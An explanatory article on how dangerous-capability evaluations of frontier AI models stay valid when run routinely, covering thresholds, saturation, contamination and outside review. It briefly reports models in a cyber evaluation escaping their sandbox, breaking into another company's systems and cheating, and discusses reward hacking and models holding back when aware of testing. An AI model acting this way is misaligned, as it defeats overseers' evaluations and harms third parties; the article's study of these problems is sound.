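# Keeping dangerous-capability evaluations valid in routine use

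## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what changes when it becomes routine?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Developers run them before releasing a frontier model (one that is among the most capable) and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. The tests measure ability rather than intention because even a perfectly obedient model can help someone build a weapon.

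In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, an impressive skill is not always dangerous. A model that explains uranium enrichment changes little for a novice, who still has no centrifuges, but possibly more for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

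The first dangerous-capability evaluations were one-off research studies. Developers now run such evaluations on almost every frontier release, often reusing tasks, software and scoring rules from evaluations of earlier models.

### One test from each field

A common biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with the model. Experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any model that reaches this average as notable.

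ExploitGym is a public cyber test that researchers at UC Berkeley built with several universities and AI companies. It gives an AI agent a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. The agent proves success by reading a secret password stored outside the area it has permission to use. Agents sometimes get in through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks that the attack used the intended one. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Transparency Hub that its own runs use the same model as both agent and judge.

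Anthropic built an internal test of automated AI research from real engineering problems that its staff had already solved. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 55.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%.

### How a score feeds a release decision

The figures of 0.221 and 85% are marks on particular tests. A threshold is a broader level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it can fully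 replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress.

Test scores are only part of the evidence for these judgements. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for each. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability and protects it with filters that block harmful requests in real time, access controls and security against theft. The model also did well on a test related to CB-2, in which it had to predict and design RNA sequences. It beat at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, largely because experts who tried to plan attacks with it found that it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement.

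A high or unclear score leads to more protection. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A low score can justify leaving such safeguards off. Inferring from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability is called a rule-out, and a mistaken rule-out can put a model into general use without those safeguards.

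### The steps of one run

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plainly describes what an evaluation run involves. METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. It scores models on a task suite, a fixed collection of more than a hundred problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

To interpret a model's results, METR needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance or completion time of people on the same tasks. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Because the professionals start each task without prior context, METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

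A run on a new model then goes as follows.

1. The team sets up access and learns how the model behaves. For an unreleased model this includes access controls and debugging. For an open one, the team must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains none of the private task data.
2. The team picks a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it through a task, and adjusts it on a small development set. This work is elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance on a test. It removes failures that come from the software and would otherwise look like failures of the model.
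3. The model attempts each task in a larger, separate test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, under limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. A grader can be a program, an AI model or a person; METR designs its tasks so that a program can do the job.
4. The team looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a pass by exploiting a loophole. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. The team also checks that the model had enough text budget to finish.
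5. Several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores.
6. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time.

The repeated attempts matter because models are inconsistent near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, where the outcome of a single attempt would depend on luck.

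The check for cheating also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

In theory the 1,000 runs take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

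### From prototype to pipeline

In a research prototype, the people who wrote the test also read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. If a task turns out to be broken, or the grader passes wrong answers, they change the test and run it again before they publish. A team running a routine pipeline has fewer chances to do this. It inherits tasks that other people wrote, uses a program or an AI model for most of the grading, and interprets each result by comparing it with the last model's.

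Anthropic's biology testing of Mythos 5.1 shows how an inherited test can stay in use after evaluators lose confidence in it. One automated test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the security checks of gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic doubts that the results are a good indication of whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would produce no working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test, but ran it once more and reported the result for completeness. If the test had still been a prototype, these doubts would probably have led its developers to revise the scoring.

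Developers now also assess new models by comparing them with earlier ones. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a developer can infer that a new model is acceptable if it scores consistently below one the developer has already judged safe to release. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026. It ran only automated biology tests, without human experts, and concluded that Haiku 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold because stronger models had not crossed it. OpenAI takes a related shortcut in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which generally uses safety results for GPT-5.5 in place of results for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model in a setting that uses more computing power. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter.

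This saves a great deal of work but relies on two assumptions. One is that the judgement about the earlier model was right, since any error in that judgement carries over to every model compared with the earlier one. The other is that abilities rise and fall together, which they do not always do. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5 on most tests, yet Anthropic found it better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, predicting the properties of sequences. It then struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the finding did not change the conclusion. Frontier Model Forum recommends asking specialists about this sort of case, since they can spot a gain in a narrow, risky area that general scores do not show.

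The pace of releases explains much of the appeal of shortcuts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its card for Sonnet 4.6 both came out in February. Its next cards were dated 28 May (Opus 4.8), 9 June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5), 30 June (Sonnet 5), 24 July (Opus 5) and 1 September (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1). Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed later in September and Haiku 5.5 in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. From Opus 4.8 onward, that makes nine releases in under six months, or about one every three weeks. Readers have had trouble keeping up as well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June commentary on the forum LessWrong, has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card", in which the writer skims whatever has not changed much since the last three cards.

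An outside tester that needs one to two weeks per model and has other work will miss some models. When METR updated its results on 8 May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Routine testing covers more models than one-off studies do, including small ones like Haiku 5.5 that would never justify a study of their own. It is also much faster than the most realistic alternative, in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum considers such exercises too expensive to repeat for every model. Routine testing also makes results comparable. For example, METR's time horizons show a trend across models going back to 2019, which no single study could have shown.

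### From a low score to a missing capability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same result can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The first result is therefore good evidence that AI helps non-experts write protocols, but weak evidence that it helps them produce viruses.

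For a rule-out, the property that matters most is sensitivity, the probability that a test flags a model that does have the capability. Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity (the probability that the test clears a model without the capability) and *p* for the chance, before the test, that the model has it. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

(1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)].

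In an invented example where *p* is 30% and both *s* and *c* are 90%, a low score reduces the chance that the model has the capability to about 5%. If sensitivity has fallen to 50%, the same score leaves a 19% chance. The starting chance, *p*, also tends to rise with each generation of models. If it reaches 60%, a low score leaves a 14% chance even when sensitivity is still 90%. A low score on an unchanged test can therefore become a weaker reason to rule out the capability each year.

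Developers can rarely measure an evaluation's sensitivity directly, because that would require a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Instead, they have to argue for it step by step. The argument from "the model scored low" to "the model lacks the capability" depends on several smaller conclusions, each of which can be wrong for a different reason.

- *The model failed most of the tasks.* This follows from the score only if the grader passes right answers and fails wrong ones. Grader drift, a change over time in how the same quality of work is scored, breaks this link.
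- *The model cannot do the tasks.* A failure shows inability only if the model was performing at its best. Weak elicitation breaks the link, and so do refusals. Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, breaks the link if the model then holds back.
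- *The model is weaker than the experts or earlier models in the comparison.* This needs the same test under the same conditions, so changes to the scaffold or the task suite can break it. After Anthropic updated its VCT software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 where it had scored 0.59, and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 where it had scored 0.56. The two models swapped places, though Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. Contamination, in which a model gains from exposure to a test's tasks or answers, usually raises scores and so seldom causes a false low. But if it raised the earlier model's score, a stronger new model can look no better. Saturation, where top models score too near the maximum to tell apart, removes the comparison altogether; according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached that state with Opus 4.6.
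- *The model lacks the dangerous capability.* Here the tasks must stand for the harmful work itself. A model that fails at inventing new biological threats might, Frontier Model Forum points out, still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, each of which fails alone. Dangers for which nobody wrote a task break this link.
- *The conclusion still holds after release.* Prompting methods and tools improve, sometimes within months, and a model that failed a test at launch may later pass it. Frontier Model Forum suggests giving results a limited period of validity. The link breaks when nobody has the job of refreshing or retiring the test.

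## What happens when models reach the top of the scale?

A saturated test, on which every new model scores close to full marks, can no longer rank those models or show where their abilities end. Most of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research were saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and several common biology tests were saturated a year earlier. A developer whose tests are saturated needs some other reason to believe that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or has to act as if the model has it.

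### How to tell that a test has saturated

A benchmark is a standard test that many developers share. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. High scores alone are not enough, because scores of 95% and 97% may reflect a real difference between two models on a test with thousands of questions, though they may not on a short test. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, therefore compares the gap between leading models with the error in measuring it. The definition does not require models to match human experts, because models can all beat people and still differ from one another.

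Write *s*₁ for the best model's score, *s*₅ for the fifth-best model's score, and *m* for the number of tasks that the calculation counts. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

SE = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

and the saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high.

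Suppose the best model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the fifth-best solves 95. The standard error of this 2-point gap is 2.8 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 5.4 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% confidence level. Distinguishing a 2-point gap from chance would take roughly 740 tasks. Comparing the two models task by task does not help much. Even if the better model solved every task the other one did, its lead would rest on two tasks, and luck could easily produce that.

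With *m* = 100, the index for this pair is 0.59, which counts as moderate. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of tasks, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not get a low index just because of their size. With *m* = 10, the index for the same two scores is 0.95, which counts as very high.

This sensitivity affects the study's main result. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' release documents and widely cited papers, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation. When they used the full number of tasks instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. This change can only lower the index, so the total of 29 would shrink, but the order of the benchmarks changed little.

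The index also measures only how tightly the top models cluster. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest possible score, so five models stuck at 40% can look as saturated as five models at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call a cluster below the ceiling stagnation, and it can end abruptly. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract puzzles on which models clustered until developers changed how they built the models. When models stagnate at a low score on a dangerous-capability test, the result may be reassuring only until the next such change.

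Across the 60 benchmarks, saturation was most consistently linked to older age and smaller size. The raw effect of age was modest. About 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation either.

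### Why full marks settle so little

Most dangerous-capability tests are easier than the harmful tasks they stand in for. Answering questions about virology, for example, is easier than producing a virus. A model that fails the questions probably cannot guide someone through the rest of the work, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) likewise treat a low score on a biology benchmark as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as very ambiguous.

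The probabilities show how much information a ceiling removes. With *p*, *s* and *c* standing for the prior chance, sensitivity and specificity as before, the chance that the model has the capability after a high score is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 30% and both *s* and *c* are 90%, a high score raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to 79%. On a saturated test, nearly every frontier model scores high whether it is dangerous or not, so specificity falls sharply. If *s* is 100% and *c* is 10%, a high score raises the chance from 30% to only 32%.

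A developer whose model reaches the ceiling can therefore no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, though the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The developer also can't tell how far the model's abilities exceed the test, and two models with full marks could differ greatly in how much they would add to a real attack. Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known faults, because full marks then create false confidence that the question is settled.

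### The record in biology, cyber and AI research

Ho and Berg looked at the published biology evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sources of questions were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench covers the work of a biology research assistant, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below human experts on the public biology question sets. By mid-2025 they clearly beat the experts on most of them, and LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated.

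Even before models saturated them, LAB-Bench and WMDP were weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. They found VCT much more informative because it asks about practical problems that virologists solve from experience, and the answers are not online.

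VCT was the exception in 2025 and still leaves room for higher scores. Anthropic's recent models score between 0.55 and 0.59, about two and a half times the expert average. VCT is therefore not saturated by the EvalEval definition. But these models all easily pass the expert average, the mark that Anthropic watches, so it no longer distinguishes one new model from another. Their scores are close together, which looks more like stagnation, although a few models from one developer are too few to be sure.

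In cyber, real software gave clearer evidence than any benchmark. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, covers two established benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, and a test based on the Firefox 147 browser. But the finding Anthropic cites for its release decision is that, outside these tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. Anthropic gave access only to partners who maintain important software, for defensive work. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds, had not required this restriction.

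A test of finding flaws in real software has no maximum score, so a model cannot saturate it. But evaluators cannot easily repeat the test, because once the software's developers fix a flaw, the next model faces a different problem. The number of flaws each model finds therefore depends partly on how many its predecessors left to find.

Models reached the top of the scale fastest on tests of AI research ability. Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one, but it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound.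 By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

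Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but their tasks are slow to make and human baselines for them are expensive. Anthropic has built at least one such test, a set of real engineering problems, on which Opus 5.5 scored well below the threshold for replacing researchers. METR said that it would need more hard tasks, ready for routine use, before testing alone could bound the capabilities of a model like Mythos 5. METR's suite already stops giving reliable estimates at a time horizon of around 16 hours, and each completed human baseline for a task that takes an expert a month requires a month of paid work.

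### Asking the staff

Developers have turned to several other kinds of evidence. For AI research, the Mythos Preview card adds a survey of Anthropic's staff, examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers, a trend line of overall capability and results from outside testing.

A survey can cover the open-ended parts of a job that nobody has managed to turn into a task, such as choosing what to investigate next, and it costs almost nothing to repeat. However, it measures how productive people feel. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

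Anthropic's own staff reported far larger speed gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of METR's investigation at the company, describes informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Their answers for October averaged roughly a twelvefold gain in personal speed from the best internal model. METR gave the polls little weight. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

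Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, thinks the figure may be about right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Part of that improvement comes from growth in computing power, which AI has not accelerated, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly 10 times the labour, close to what the staff reported.

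The argument depends heavily on the weight given to labour. A true twelvefold gain makes the discovery of better algorithms about 3.5 times as fast if labour counts for half, but only 1.9 times as fast if it counts for a quarter. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Even an accurate survey answer cannot show whether a company has doubled its rate of progress unless someone also knows how much labour matters.

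### Comparing models and extending trends

A developer can also ask whether a new model differs enough from the last one to change an earlier conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires this comparison when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models. Anthropic found Mythos Preview stronger in biology than its predecessors but "effectively similar" in overall risk.

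Such a comparison can show that a new model is only a small step beyond Opus 4.6, but that is no more reassuring than the case that Opus 4.6 itself posed little risk. For AI research, that case was in dispute. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

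Trend lines extend the comparison over many models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can keep rising after some of them saturate. It can also show when the pace of progress changes. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the trend predicted, and Anthropic had to explain the gain, which it attributed to factors other than AI speeding up research.

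According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

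The conclusions also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders do not normally see them.

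A new model can also match the trend exactly and still cross a threshold. METR judged Mythos 5 to be a roughly on-trend advance, but needed other evidence to conclude that it probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. That evidence included the model's tendency to misread subtle instructions and to focus on the wrong measures of success.

### Trials with people

In biology, the main alternative to a question set is a trial with people. In some trials, experts judge a model's plans, which is largely how Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold. Others, called uplift trials, compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. Both kinds address the real concern more directly than multiple-choice questions do, because they show what a person can do with the model.

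Trials can have ceilings too. Ho and Berg examined the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon. The group with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. The system card did not give the scale's range, so readers could not tell whether the threshold was reachable.

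Text-based trials also don't test manual skill or access to equipment, which sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons argue are the hard parts. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, but that only physical trials could fully answer them. They suggest running physical trials at intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each release. Such a trial may still overstate the danger if it supplies a working laboratory, which many attackers would struggle to get. It may also understate the danger if it uses paid volunteers for a few weeks, since a real attacker could be more determined and take longer.

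### Outside testers and old transcripts

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score, but saturation weakens their tests just as much and pushes them towards evidence that only the developer has. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: the results of 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran a small number of tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

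That arrangement can catch an error in the developer's reasoning. It is less able to catch an error in the developer's data.

Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions have tried to get more information from saturated tests. Two models may solve the same task with very different levels of skill, and the transcripts show the difference. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the researchers chose tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They gave an AI judge only the successful transcripts, had it compare models in pairs, and used its verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on harder tasks.

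For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, predictions from transcripts had an error 5.3 times lower than a baseline that ignored the transcripts. That baseline is easy to beat because it predicts that each new model will only match the average earlier one. So the comparison shows that transcripts contain useful information, but not that using them predicts better than a simple trend line.

The method also failed on the first reasoning models, where a safety team would most need it. These models appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering, and judges from late 2024 underestimated them. In maths and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods the researchers examined. It also needs nearly complete transcripts. On cyber tasks, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers hid the models' reasoning, and to 0.79 when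 they hid tool use. Developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, so outside testers would frequently lack it.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

When no test can rule out a capability, a developer can stop trying to rule it out and add the safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the protections it then called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and did not say that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg largely agreed. They thought the evidence did not strongly show that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but made it plausible enough to justify protection.

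This makes saturation much less dangerous, because a mistaken judgement now inconveniences legitimate users instead of leaving a dangerous model unprotected. It leaves open how much help the model gives and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The same problem also arises at the next threshold. Anthropic has accepted that Mythos 5.1 can help people with basic training, but it still has to show that the model cannot replace scarce experts, and models are improving on those tests too.

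The approach suits automated AI research less well. A filter that blocks harmful requests from customers doesn't restrict a developer's use of its own model to build the next one. Treating the threshold for automated AI research as crossed would mean changing how the developer works, which gives it more reason to dispute whether the evidence is strong enough.

### Do the developers' conclusions follow?

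Zach Stein-Perlman, founder of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers often report strong results without explaining why those results still indicate safety. This explanation matters more when models reach the top of the scale, because the score can no longer support the safety claim by itself. Ho and Berg found similar gaps. They accept that companies must keep some details from potential attackers, but note that the reports also omit harmless ones, such as the range of a scoring scale.

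Anthropic says in its defence that it never relied on scores alone. For Mythos Preview, it justified its conclusion by saying that something other than AI had caused the above-trend gains. But outsiders could not check this explanation, because they would have needed to know what Anthropic's researchers had changed and what their models had contributed.

Critics working from public evidence can also underestimate the risk. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times. If even attentive critics expected too little, a conclusion that looks cautious to outsiders may not be cautious enough.

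### METR's review of the August Risk Report

METR got a much closer look between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. It published two documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's August conclusions, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

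METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of research, while the risk judgement concerns the harm the models could lead to.

The disagreement was about a twofold increase in the pace of progress. As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, for a model to cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration, capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

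Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

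The difficulty is the same as with scores of 95% and 97% on 100 tasks. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in the estimate, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The conclusion then depends on whether a developer treats the threshold as uncrossed until there is clear evidence that it has been crossed, or as crossed until the evidence rules that out. Anthropic took the second approach to biology in 2025.

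Most of the METR team judged that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview. By October, METR thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but it stressed that this share was a subjective estimate.

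Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where redactions affected its findings, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but the size of the speed-up was hard to determine.

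Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material either, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, published the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

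## Does reusing a test leak it to the models?

A model can also reach the top of a scale through contamination, meaning that it has seen the test before or finds the answers while taking it. Reuse makes contamination more likely because each run could leak the tasks and gives the developer another score to tune against. The measured effect ranges from less than half a percentage point on one question set to about 15 points on a common cyber test.

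### Five routes

The best-known way for a test to leak is through training data, because developers train models on vast collections of web pages, some of which contain test tasks or solutions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for six multiple-choice benchmarks online and found leakage of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Leaked questions clearly raised scores on two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

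Even if the questions stay secret, a model may have seen their source material in training, because that material may be public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports, which a model may well have read. In a dangerous-capability test, this is a fault when the question is supposed to measure something other than knowledge of the material, such as the ability to work out why an experiment failed. If the question checks whether a model knows a published laboratory method, memorisation is not a fault, because a model that has memorised the method can pass it on to an attacker.

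Records of earlier runs can leak a test that was never published. Each run produces transcripts containing the tasks and often the right answers. These can end up in training data if a tester publishes them, the company hosting the model keeps them, or a developer reuses its own logs, so METR looks for hosts that retain none of its private task data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, warn that shared logs can spread test data beyond its original source, though they did not measure how often this happens. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that test developers could share their solutions only on request.

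Developers may also train on close imitations of the tasks. Keeping the test private does not prevent this, because new questions can still follow a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score well on newly written maths problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. But imitations can also teach the real skill. A model that has practised on hundreds of hacking puzzles may be better at hacking, in which case its higher score is correct. The gain is false only if it disappears on tasks that do not share the pattern.

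An agent can also look up the answer during the test, on the web or in files the testers left accessible. Even a task written after the model's training can leak this way.

Even if no tasks leak, a developer who tries many versions of a model, or many prompts and scaffolds, and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck on those particular tasks.

### How far a leak can move a score

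A simple mixture formula gives the size of the error:

observed score = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

Here *c* is the share of tasks that have leaked, *m* is the model's success rate on the leaked tasks, and *p* is its true ability (its success rate on tasks it has not seen). Earlier, *c* and *p* stood for specificity and prior chance. The formula assumes that leaked tasks are as hard as the others.

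Suppose 30% of the tasks have leaked, and the model solves 95% of those but would solve only 40% of the tasks if none had leaked. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%, which overstates its true ability by 16.5 percentage points. In general, the error is *c* × (*m* − *p*), where *c* is the share of tasks that have leaked, *m* is the model's success rate on those tasks, and *p* is its true ability. The error is smaller if few tasks have leaked, or if the model could have solved most of them anyway.

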